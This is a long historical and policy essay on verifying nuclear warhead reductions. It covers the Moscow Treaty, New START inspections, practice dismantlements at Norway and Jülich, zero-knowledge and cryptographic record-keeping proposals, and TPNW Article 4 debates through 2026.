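A government that wanted to authenticate warheads in the 2000s could not have bought or borrowed a device that both sides had good reason to trust. In 2010, after more than a decade of work, Fuller wrote that it would be a breakthrough for anyone to demonstrate an authentication process that had passed independent review.

The harm a rigged measuring device could do depended on what it was used for. At Mayak, Russia could have used one to pass off other material as warhead plutonium, but this would have gained it little while it still had thousands of warheads. If the two countries had been cutting to a few hundred warheads each, the same deception could have hidden a large part of an arsenal. The governments could therefore have accepted an imperfect machine at Mayak and learned from using it. They never did, because Russia would not let Americans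 measure the plutonium before it was recast, and better equipment would not have changed that. The Trilateral Initiative also ended although its specialists reported that they were ready to proceed.

For these two projects, political decisions stopped the measurements before distrust of the equipment could. Those decisions also made the technical problem harder to solve. Luke argues that designers cannot develop an information barrier in the abstract, because they need to know which objects inspectors will measure under a particular agreement and which secrets a leak would expose. Once the talks on Mayak and the Trilateral Initiative ended, designers no longer had an agreement to design for.

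## 2002–2018: a warhead limit without verification, then New START's inspections

On 13 November 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whether or not Russia followed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush thought a handshake with Vladimir Putin would be enough, while Putin wanted a "reliable and verifiable agreement". The Moscow Treaty, which they signed on 24 May 2002, was legally binding, as Putin had wanted, and included most of the terms Bush had wanted.

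Russia had asked for counting rules, elimination procedures and inspections like those in START I, with a lower limit. When the Pentagon indicated that it would store the warheads it removed, Russia also insisted that the United States eliminate them, for the same reason it had objected to the hedge stockpile in the 1990s. The administration refused because it wanted to be able to put them back. It also did not want to pay to destroy launchers. The Navy, for example, planned to convert four Trident submarines, which had room for nearly 800 warheads, to carry conventional weapons, and it wanted to leave their launch tubes in place.

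The two governments never agreed on what a deployed warhead was. The United States counted reentry vehicles on missiles in their launchers, and bombs and cruise missiles on bombers or in storage at bomber bases. It left out spares and any submarine in overhaul. Russia suggested it would count by missile type, roughly as START I did. An inspector with full access to both arsenals could have counted the weapons, but the two official totals would still not have been comparable.

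### Why the Bush administration wanted no verification

Secretary of State Colin Powell, defending the treaty before the Senate in July 2002, said that the administration had not sought any new verification measures and that the treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction*, 2002).

He argued mainly that the United States would have made the cuts anyway. The Pentagon had decided that 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads were enough for American security. Powell told the senators that if Russia had chosen to stay at 6,000, Bush would have accepted that. On this reasoning, checking Russia's numbers had little point, because a Russian violation would not have changed American plans.

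Powell also argued that detailed verification belonged to a time when the two countries distrusted each other. Bush took the same view and called Russia a friend in his letter to the Senate, printed in the White House's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002). Because the administration used good relations as a reason not to ask for verification in 2002, the collapse of US–Russian relations cannot explain why it was missing.

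There was a more practical reason for refusing to destroy warheads. Russia could still make new ones and the United States was not doing so, so Powell wanted to keep old warheads in case of technical faults or new threats. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, did not believe that destroying old warheads would make the cuts permanent. Garamone (2002) reported for the military's press service that Rumsfeld thought a country could reverse any nuclear reduction if it spent enough.

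The administration had earlier shown more interest in verification. In early 2002, Pentagon officials who opposed binding limits on weapons wanted any binding provisions to cover only the verification of deployed warheads. In March, Bush called verification "the most important thing", but the treaty he signed in May contained no verification procedures.

Accounts differ on what happened in between. In testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment, Gottemoeller, then an analyst there, said that American negotiators had reportedly offered some warhead transparency measures and that Russia was not ready to accept them. Powell said that Russia, contrary to press reports, had never proposed a system for verifying the elimination of warheads. Both could be right if Russia wanted the United States to destroy its stored warheads but did not want Americans watching Russia do the same. The United States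 may also have offered exchanges of information that Powell did not regard as verification. Neither government made verification a condition of signing.

The 2002 treaty is the clearest case of leaders limiting warheads without asking for verification methods they already had. Nobody had a trusted machine for authenticating a warhead in 2002, but inspectors had been counting reentry vehicles under START I for years. Negotiators could have adapted those inspections to check the number of deployed warheads, as they did eight years later in New START.

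### Relying on START I

The administration's best defence was that START I's inspections would continue until December 2009. Gottemoeller supported the new treaty partly for this reason. She said START I had more than 500 pages of tested procedures, which START II would also have relied on, so the new treaty did not need to repeat them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that START I's inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. The American counting method for the Moscow Treaty, however, depended on the number actually on board. Powell acknowledged that START I's provisions did not extend to the Moscow Treaty and had been designed with different counting rules in mind. He still expected the provisions to add to what the United States knew about Russian forces.

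The limit took effect on 31 December 2012, the same day the Moscow Treaty expired and three years after START I was due to expire. When Senator Lugar raised the three-year gap, Powell replied that they had some seven years to find an answer.

Senator Biden, who chaired the hearings, challenged Powell's point that no earlier treaty had required the destruction of warheads. Biden said those treaties had required the destruction of launchers, which left stored warheads with no launchers to return to. The new treaty allowed a country to keep both its warheads and its launchers. Another witness, Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, pointed out in testimony reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group that the treaty did not provide for the stockpile monitoring that Biden's condition had called for in 1992. The Senate approved the treaty anyway in March 2003.

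### New START's counting rules

START I expired on 5 December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. For the 14 months between the two treaties, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles. In June 2010 General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, warned Congress that without New START the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing" (Liang and Kimball 2026, *New START on the Brink*).

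The treaty set three limits, which took effect in February 2018.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and nuclear bombers | 700 | One each |
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | One for each reentry vehicle on a missile; one for each bomber |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | One each |

START I assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, and one carrying a conventional weapon still counted as one warhead.

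The bomber rule was much looser, counting each bomber as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the largest load at 16 to 20 weapons, so 60 bombers would use up 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed but might be able to deliver 960 or more. The negotiators chose one as a compromise, since neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and a true count would usually have been zero. American officials also argued that bombers were too slow for a surprise first strike and therefore less dangerous.

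Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year: ten Type One inspections at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections at places that held only non-deployed systems.

### Inspecting one missile

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, gives the following procedure for an American team of up to ten people that lands in Russia to inspect a base with missile silos.

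The inspectors name the base only after they arrive in the country. The host then has one hour to stop anyone there from opening silo doors or beginning work on reentry vehicles, and 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the base.

At the base, an escort gives the team leader a written list of how many reentry vehicles are on each deployed missile there. The team leader then picks one missile to inspect, so the host has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which one the inspectors will see.

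The inspectors check the silo's position with a satellite receiver and watch the door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away. If the host removes the front section and takes it to a building, the inspectors follow it, search the building for other reentry vehicles, and watch or seal the exits.

The host can cover the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight, but the covers must not hide how many there are. Inspectors can measure a hard cover before the host uses it. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away. If the list gives three reentry vehicles for that missile, the inspectors should see three covered shapes. Afterwards they search the viewing area for any reentry vehicles the host might have removed.

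A missile can also carry decoys and ballast, which do not count towards the limit. The host must convince the inspectors that these objects are not nuclear, and may use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors take background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and use the average to calculate a comparison number. They then place the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object and take two readings. If the average of these two readings is no higher than the comparison number, they record the object as non-nuclear.

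Inspectors do not use the detector on a reentry vehicle that the host has declared as a warhead. As under START I, the host would not benefit from declaring a dummy as a warhead. It would gain more by passing off a real warhead as a decoy, which the detector could help expose. A genuine decoy has no nuclear secrets to reveal, so both sides can see the reading and the test needs no information barrier. The test would work less well on a warhead containing only highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

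### The chance of catching a violation

Inspectors could see only a small share of the missiles each year. Suppose a country has 200 deployed missiles and 20 of them carry more reentry vehicles than it has declared. If inspectors choose ten different missiles at random, the chance that all ten are honest is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

The inspectors therefore have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If the cheating continued for three years and they made a new random choice each year, the chance would rise to 96 per cent. But if only one missile were in violation, ten inspections a year would give them a 5 per cent annual chance of finding it.

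A country that put one extra warhead on each of 20 missiles would exceed its declared total by only 20, about 1 per cent of the treaty's limit. To gain a larger advantage, it would have to put extra warheads on more missiles, which would raise the chance of detection, or put several on each, which would make any discovery harder to explain as a mistake.

The real odds could be better or worse. Inspections of bomber bases counted toward the same ten, so if the inspectors used four for bombers, they could check only six missiles and their chance in the example would fall to 47 per cent. They also had to choose a base before choosing a missile, and could visit no more than two bases twice in a year. But they could use satellite pictures and other intelligence to look where they thought cheating was most likely.

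### What the count left out

The count covered only the warheads on missiles that day and left out those in storage. By some estimates cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads from storage within a decade. That is more than the treaty's limit for deployed warheads, and Russia had even more in reserve. The ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers made a rapid build-up harder, but either side could still put warheads back into empty places on its missiles.

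New START also excluded non-strategic warheads. Its inspectors could count the covered reentry vehicles on a missile, but they could not tell whether each one contained a nuclear explosive.

New START's scope was narrow partly because the presidents instructed their negotiators in July 2009 to limit delivery vehicles and their associated warheads, with a simpler and cheaper version of START I's verification system. The AVNG had been demonstrated at Sarov only a few weeks earlier, but the negotiators did not need such a machine under those instructions. They were also trying to finish before START I expired that December.

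American officials wanted a later treaty to cover stored and non-strategic warheads, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Gottemoeller had told the Senate in 2002 that dismantling warheads was among the most sensitive work either country did. She said that Russia had been unable to accept an American proposal for warhead transparency during the preparatory talks for START III, which ran until 2000. This suggests that demanding access to warhead plants might have delayed or prevented New START. But it is an American account of Russian reluctance, and Gottemoeller later said that neither country was willing to open those plants. She regarded New START's warhead count as a step towards verifying the elimination of warheads.

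### The inspections and the Senate's request

Both governments announced that they had met the limits by 5 February 2018. Inspections continued until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. If each side used its full allowance over the nine years of inspections, it made 162 visits, including 90 to bases with deployed missiles or bombers.

Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that besides checking compliance, the visits had helped American intelligence agencies understand Russian forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, expected that without inspections, estimates of those forces would become much less precise and commanders would ask for more weapons as a result.

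The inspection record shows that US and Russian military officers could let foreign inspectors stand within a few metres of a nuclear-armed missile year after year. It is weaker evidence that the officers would have admitted inspectors to a warhead plant, where the visitors might have learned much more.

When the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, its resolution called for the United States to seek talks with Russia on non-strategic warheads, which the treaty did not cover. As in 1992, the Senate could not make Russia agree. Much of the argument over approval had been about modernising American nuclear forces, for which Senator Jon Kyl and his allies wanted a long-term plan and budget. The administration offered more money for the weapons complex, but Kyl still voted against the treaty.

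The request did not lead to an agreement. According to Liang and Kimball, Putin rejected Obama's attempt in 2013 to start talks on cutting the two arsenals by a further third. In 2026 Gottemoeller still described limits on non-strategic warheads as the top American priority for any new negotiation, and as a promise made when the Senate approved New START.

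## 2005–2025: how ready the technology was

A treaty on stored or non-strategic warheads would have needed methods that New START's inspectors never used. Specialists disagreed about how ready those methods were, partly because they defined "ready" differently.

In the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a committee of the National Academies concluded that the tools for monitoring declared warheads at declared sites either existed or needed only some further development. These tools included tags, seals, radiation measurements and encrypted declarations. The council called this conclusion more optimistic than most people concerned with the subject might have expected.

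Fuller, who had directed nonproliferation programmes at an Energy Department laboratory, agreed in 2010, calling it "quite feasible" to confirm the dismantlement of declared warheads. But he wrote that very few devices had gone beyond the prototype stage or faced rigorous independent review, and even fewer had been through any country's certification process. He expected governments to be reluctant to base treaties on unproven equipment.

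A laboratory can show that a detector recognises a warhead long before a government would rely on the result for its security. Before then, outsiders have to try to fool the device, the host country has to certify it, and the inspectors have to authenticate it. Almost no device had passed all of these tests by 2010.

The optimism also applied only to declared warheads. Better detectors would not help inspectors who did not know where undeclared warheads were. The committee thought that even with cooperation and good intelligence, Russia could probably hide the equivalent of several hundred weapons. It put the figure at one or two dozen for China, and at most one or two each for Israel, India and Pakistan. The Russian figure was high because the stockpile was so large and old that American estimates were uncertain by several thousand weapons.

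Later assessments were less encouraging. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that methods designed for existing treaties would be inadequate for future monitoring. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) reports that GAO has since pointed to practical difficulties such as the small size and mobility of warheads. *Nuclear arms control and disarmament verification* (Kirchner, 2023) described the concepts for verifying disarmament as "still missing", although Kirchner had helped to organise two of the most elaborate practice dismantlements.

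### A mock bomb in Norway

Britain began studying how to verify warhead reductions after a defence review in 1998. In 2005 it offered to work with a country that had no nuclear weapons, and Norway joined it in 2007. The partners staged two inspection visits at a Norwegian nuclear site, in December 2008 and June 2009, according to Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project.

The exercise simulated a treaty under which a fictional nuclear power would dismantle ten bombs. Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons played the inspectors, which reduced the risk of giving away British secrets. The inspectors followed one mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

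Each country built an information barrier to a joint design, using ordinary commercial parts. The inspectors could ask the host to replace a module, and could then examine the one it had removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data, where a hidden switch would be most useful.

The device correctly showed a green light all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, but said that more measurements and documents could make them more certain that the bomb was of the declared type. The device tested only for cobalt-60, so a container holding only a suitable cobalt source would also have passed. Nobody tried to cheat, and the players only pretended to authenticate the equipment, because doing it properly was too difficult.

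The visits were more useful for finding weaknesses in the procedures. The agreement required the host's staff to take every measurement, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all. The host also ran short of escorts and at times left inspectors alone with the containers. With a real warhead, either mistake could have exposed secrets. On another occasion, the inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container. The host refused, suspecting a ploy, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

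These problems seem fixable with more staff and rehearsals. A treaty would still have needed a way to prove that the object was a warhead, and a device that had withstood serious attempts to rig it.

British ministers had reasons to pay for the research even without a treaty in prospect. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, connects the research to divisions in the governing Labour Party, more than a quarter of whose MPs voted in March 2007 against plans to keep Britain's nuclear weapons. Ministers could point to the verification work as evidence that they took disarmament seriously. Plant does not think this was their only motive, but he notes that Britain made its own warhead cuts without verification and belonged to no nuclear arms control agreement except the treaty banning nuclear tests.

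### Practice dismantlements at Jülich

In March 2015 the United States started a larger project, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. By October 2023 its members were 30 states and the European Union. The partnership first worked out procedures for monitoring warhead dismantlement, then extended them to the stages before and after, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022).

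France and Germany organised the partnership's first comprehensive practice dismantlement at the Jülich research centre in Germany in September 2019. Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues report that people from 11 countries took part as inspectors, hosts or evaluators. The organisers repeated the exercise with more advanced equipment in April 2022, according to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*.

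| Task | Equipment | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the warhead was the same object as before | Template device from Sandia | Did not show that the object had ever been a warhead |
| Look for material hidden in the dismantlement room | Gamma-ray camera | Shielding could hide a source |
| Stop people carrying material out | Doorway monitor with neutron and gamma-ray detectors | Needed about 50 grams of plutonium, without much shielding |
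| Keep the recovered material in its container | Electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop | Recorded an opening but could not prevent it |
| Protect photographs and video from alteration | Hashes noted by the inspectors | Could not reveal changes made before hashing |

The organisers used a mixture of californium-252 and barium-133 to imitate the radiation from about 50 grams of plutonium, a tenth of the smallest amount in any American plutonium pit. The mixture gave the detectors real radiation to measure, but it could not show whether the template device would recognise a warhead. Sandia had developed the device for that purpose, but at Jülich it only checked that nobody had swapped the object between measurements.

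The exercise also left out the removal of the explosives, because the building was not suitable for simulating it. The mock warhead arrived with its explosives supposedly already removed. Removing the explosives completes dismantlement, so the inspectors at Jülich monitored only what came afterwards.

As in Norway, the players assumed the equipment was trustworthy. Tags indicated that both sides had already authenticated it. The players also followed a detailed script, because the organisers feared that improvising could break the chain of custody.

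NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* argues that countries with and without nuclear weapons can create a disarmament process with "credible and concrete verification measures". The exercises are good evidence that the two groups can work together without an obvious risk to secrets, but much weaker evidence that the measures would catch deliberate deception by a government.

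Other exercises filled some of the gaps. In 2019 about 30 experts measured plutonium at a research centre in Mol, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden rehearsed an inspection at a former British nuclear weapons base, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reports. But to show that the whole process worked, a nuclear-armed state would have had to let foreign inspectors follow a real warhead through a real plant.

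### Measurements that never record the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without storing a classified template. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead towards a bank of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring it to about 1,000. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one detector, the host loads 700. Since every detector ends up with about the same total, the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's design. A fake that added only 200 counts at that detector would leave the total at 900, more than three standard deviations too low. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which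 goes behind the object they are testing, so the host cannot load a set to suit a fake.

In an early laboratory test of this approach, researchers compared arrangements of metal cubes, which are much simpler than warheads. Others have proposed using the energies at which particular isotopes absorb neutrons most strongly. Perry notes that these methods often rely on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. American specialists at Pantex found in the 1990s that safety officials could approve the use of neutrons on a warhead within limits. But like any template method, this approach needs a genuine reference warhead.

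Researchers at Princeton tried to make the electronics of an information barrier easier to trust by using old computer chips. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor also used in the Apple II home computer. Its few thousand transistors are large enough to inspect under a microscope, and its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to measure warheads. An inspector could buy old chips from many sellers and pick some at random. This makes a hidden switch added at the factory very unlikely. The host could still replace the chip later, and the detector and software need checking too.

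### A sealed history for every warhead

A treaty that counted warheads would also need a way to exchange records about them. In 1990 JASON suggested using one-way mathematical functions to verify lists of deployed weapons, and the 2005 committee supported this. Fuller complained in 2010 that the idea had never received the attention it deserved.

In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) based a complete monitoring system on such records. They drew on the experience of Americans who had helped secure Russian warhead stores between 1995 and 2013. They added a menu of other measures, graded by how intrusive they are. In her foreword, Gottemoeller explains that the US Air Force and Navy would have to accept at their own bases whatever Washington demanded at Russian ones. The menu lets negotiators choose how much disruption to accept in return for more confidence,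 but they would still have to agree on the choice.

Perry describes the record system, which works as follows:

1. Each country keeps a "passport" for every warhead. Whenever somebody moves, services or dismantles the warhead, the owner adds an entry with the time, place, operation and other details.
2. The owner turns the entry into a commitment, a short code that seals the contents, as in Garwin's scheme for exchanging inventories. To do this, it combines each detail with a secret random number, hashes the result, and then combines all the hashes into one. Each entry also includes the commitment for the previous entry.
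3. The owner sends the commitment to the other country with a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, dismantlement must take place at a designated plant, and each entry must have a later time than the one before.
4. At agreed intervals, the other country chooses some commitments and asks the owner to reveal particular details. It checks the answers against the codes it already holds.

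The random numbers are essential. Without them, the other country could hash the name of every known base and see which result matched.

Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service at Pantex and later records maintenance on it. Russia receives a commitment for each entry but cannot tell that both concern the same warhead. Months later, it asks for the location, operation and link in the second entry, and learns that the operation was maintenance at Pantex and that the first entry concerned the same warhead. From the treaty's rules, Russia can then infer that the warhead was already inactive and at Pantex when the United States made the first entry.

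The system also allows for unexpected events. In one of Perry's examples, a Russian rail shipment should take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

Perry tested the software on 92 Russian and 59 American cases with invented data. Preparing and generating a proof took about 37 minutes on average, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. Producing proofs for 10,000 updates a day would occupy about 260 computers like the one used in the test, which either government could easily afford. The project team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

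The system runs an American and a Russian hash function side by side, so neither country would have to rely on one chosen by the other. As long as one of the two was sound, nobody could change a record without being detected. But secrecy would depend on both, because anyone who found a way to reverse either function could read the hidden details.

Cryptography also cannot show that an entry is true. A country could give a passport to a dummy, record a false location or leave a warhead out from the start, and the proofs would still be valid. Perry expects the underlying databases to be accurate because both countries need reliable records to avoid losing weapons, and because satellites or intercepted messages could expose false ones. But a country could keep an accurate database for itself and give the treaty system a copy with some warheads missing. Maintaining that copy for decades would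 be much riskier if inspectors could compare the revealed details with what they found at the bases. Perry presents the system as a way to track warheads without intrusive inspections, but also expects a treaty to combine it with site visits.

### Whether inspectors need to authenticate warheads

Some of the hardest technical problems arise because inspectors start with a closed container and have to establish what is inside. They could avoid this by starting while the warhead is still on a missile.

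In Fuller's version, inspectors choose several deployed missiles at random and watch the host remove the warheads. They put each warhead in a special container, tag and seal it, and take a template through an information barrier. If the templates agree, the containers stay under joint monitoring as references for that type. The random choice makes it hard to supply a false reference, because a mixture of dummies and real warheads would produce templates that disagreed. All the chosen missiles would have to carry dummies. If one missile in ten did and the inspectors chose five, the chance of that would be about one in 100,000. Arming missiles with dummies would also weaken the host's forces.

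Inspectors might not need a template for a warhead that came directly from a missile. They could follow the sealed container to the dismantlement plant and rely on the warhead's known origin. This would require dependable seals and continuous monitoring, which are easier to provide than a trusted machine for reading classified signatures.

This works best for the warheads that governments were already counting. The American hedge warheads had come off their missiles years earlier, and non-strategic warheads often stay in storage in peacetime. Moscow and Washington had most wanted to limit these weapons in the 1990s. Fuller suggests taking templates from a random sample of stored warheads and giving them an arbitrary class name. Inspectors could then track the class through dismantlement, but they still would not know whether the objects in it were real warheads. He acknowledges that specialists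 had paid very little attention to authenticating objects without a reliable history.

Another option is to verify that warheads are absent. Two countries could agree to keep non-strategic warheads away from the bases that house their aircraft and short-range missiles. Inspectors would check bunkers and containers for radiation without an information barrier, as New START's inspectors did with objects that the host said were not warheads. This could be enough for an agreement meant to give warning before either country armed those aircraft and missiles.

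An inspection that found no warheads at a site would not show how many were stored elsewhere or whether either country had destroyed any. The host could bring warheads back between visits or hide one behind heavy shielding. Inspectors could weigh and scan suspicious containers, and surprise visits would make repeated movements risky. But a government that wanted to reduce the other side's whole stockpile would still need to count and identify the stored warheads.

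### Which came first

The reluctant governments Fuller described could have kept the equipment immature indefinitely. They would not base a treaty on unproven devices, and without a treaty few people had a reason to pay for the reviews and certification needed to prove them.

The history of the encrypted lists suggests that weak demand did more to sustain this cycle than technical difficulty. More than 30 years passed between JASON's proposal and the prototype that the State Department saw. Proofs of compliance with treaty rules became practical only around 2013, but a government could have tested a simpler list of hashed declarations much earlier. Research on dismantlement also waned, according to Fuller, under Bush and Putin, who agreed on a warhead limit with no verification.

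Money and attention might not have been enough to solve equipment authentication, since it remained unsolved after many specialists had identified it as a central problem. If Obama and Medvedev had told their negotiators in 2009 to authenticate stored warheads, no certified device would have been available. The AVNG, designed for a simpler task, had taken at least seven years to build. A treaty with that requirement would probably have come years later, or the two governments would have had to accept weaker evidence.

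The United States and Russia could have counted stored warheads before solving every problem with information barriers, by using tags, seals and random checks and relying on known origins for warheads taken from missiles. The equipment for this also needed testing against determined cheating. Immature technology would therefore have limited what New START could verify if the presidents had asked for more. They did not ask, so it cannot be the main reason the treaty left out stored warheads.

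## 2017–2026: new demands for warhead limits as relations collapse

On 7 July 2017, a United Nations conference adopted a treaty that requires its members to destroy all their nuclear warheads and let an outside body verify the destruction. Three years later, the US government asked Russia to freeze its whole stockpile, including the stored and non-strategic warheads that New START left out. Neither demand led to any warhead inspections. By February 2026, the United States and Russia had also lost New START's inspections and limits.

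### A duty to eliminate warheads, with the method left open

Article 4 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons first, then cooperate with a "competent international authority" that verifies that the weapons programme is gone. Or it can join while still armed, but it must then take its weapons out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them under verification. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, and the treaty's members approve it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) gives the deadline for destruction as up to ten years. Either way, the state must also accept IAEA monitoring that gives credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material.

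The treaty does not name the authority. Its members must choose one, and if they have not done so when a nuclear-armed state joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. The treaty also gives no method for confirming that an object is a warhead. According to a United Nations transcript, the co-chairs of the members' working group on Article 4 said the text "is not prescriptive" about verification so that members can tailor the measures to each case.

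There is a good argument for this flexibility, since inspectors would need very different procedures for a state like South Africa, which had completed six devices when it gave up its programme, than for Russia, which has thousands. Prescribing a method in 2017 would also have tied members to equipment that no nuclear-armed state had certified. But the flexibility leaves all the difficult choices to a later negotiation. The treaty's members have no nuclear weapons, so many of the authority's inspectors would presumably come from countries whose citizens cannot lawfully learn warhead designs.

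Complete elimination would make part of the inspectors' job easier, but any hidden warheads would matter more. Article 4 covers factories as well as warheads, so inspectors could study closed plants and old production records without disturbing an active arsenal.

No state has yet had to verify elimination under Article 4. The treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed countries had joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). South Africa is a member, but the verification duties apply only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, and it had destroyed its own long before. Members at the conference stressed the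 need for progress on a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Many governments therefore want warhead dismantlement verified but have no warheads to inspect.

### The American proposal of 2020

In 2020, President Trump wanted a much broader agreement than New START, one that would include China and limit non-strategic weapons, of which Russia had far more than the United States. He appointed Marshall Billingslea as his arms control envoy. New START would expire in February 2021 unless the United States and Russia agreed to extend it.

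In the last months of 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted both new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. In October, Moscow said it would accept a freeze, but without the added verification. The Federation calls this a Russian rejection, which is fair because verification was one of the two conditions.

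The disagreement over verification was large. If American analysts believed that Russia had between 4,000 and 6,000 warheads when the freeze began, and Russia then built 300 more, the total could easily stay within that range and the analysts might never notice. To check a freeze, inspectors would have needed a baseline, a count of stored warheads and access to the production plants. Russia had a greater capacity to make new warheads, so the United States had more to lose from a freeze that nobody could check.

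Some Americans wanted to revive older inspection methods. Bryan Smith had analysed New START's verification in 2010 for Republicans on the Senate intelligence committee. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) called for the return of continuous monitoring at missile factories. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had watched the gates of a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors had watched one at Magna in Utah. The Defense Department put the American cost of running both sites at $12.4 million a year. These inspectors counted missiles, which are large and hard to smuggle out. Warheads are much smaller, so inspectors at a warhead plant would probably have had to search ordinary vehicles or scan them for radiation, and would have learned more about secret work inside.

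Smith also objected to New START's warhead count. Ten inspections a year covered only 2 or 3 per cent of the missiles, he wrote, so they could not prove that Russia was within the limit of 1,550 warheads. He is right about proof, though random inspections would have had a good chance of exposing cheating on many missiles. Although Smith advocated much tougher verification, he wanted inspectors to rely less on counting actual warheads on strategic missiles. He proposed returning to START I's fixed number for each type of missile, because a rule based on capacity would limit how many stored warheads each side could quickly put back.

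The negotiators also had very little time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Trump held few constructive arms control discussions with Russia in his first three years. His administration was now trying to settle in months problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Moscow had reason to wait for the presidential election in November, because Joe Biden favoured extending New START. Two weeks after taking office, Biden agreed with Putin to extend it by five years, without a warhead freeze.

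It is hard to know how much the Trump administration would have conceded for an agreement. It asked for limits on all warheads and rejected an unverified promise, which suggests that it did want verified limits. But it made the offer late, and full inspections would also have opened American storage sites and warhead plants to Russians.

### What Russia wanted to discuss

Russian officials objected to negotiating over warheads separately from other issues. In 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the news agency TASS that Moscow could not discuss arms control "in the mode of so-called compartmentalization". He meant that Washington picked the issues it cared about and left out the ones that mattered to Russia.

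Two of Russia's concerns, American missile defence and the American nuclear bombs kept in Europe, went back to the 1990s. Missile defence still gave Moscow a reason to keep more warheads. Russia keeps its non-strategic weapons mostly on its own territory, where they threaten Europe but not the American mainland. An equal limit on both countries' weapons would still have left some American bombs close enough to strike Russia, which helps to explain why Russian experts at the 1998 workshop in Washington wanted the bombs in Europe removed first.

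Albertson (2026) writes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that American officials had tried to address some of these concerns, but Russia and China rejected their offers of restraint on missile defence, conventional forces in Europe and several other subjects. If so, Russia may have used the linked demands partly to avoid talks on warheads. But Albertson places much of the blame on Moscow and Beijing, and an offer that Washington considered generous could still have fallen well short of what Russia wanted.

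### How the inspections ended

New START's inspections, which counted the reentry vehicles on chosen missiles, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The 2021 extension kept the treaty in force, and Biden and Putin announced talks on strategic stability. According to Gottemoeller's foreword to the 2024 monitoring study by Pomper and colleagues, the team began work in 2021 expecting the United States to make direct warhead limits a high priority when negotiations resumed. The team also worried that European allies could not take part, because most had lost their expertise since inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001.

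The two governments held three meetings. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

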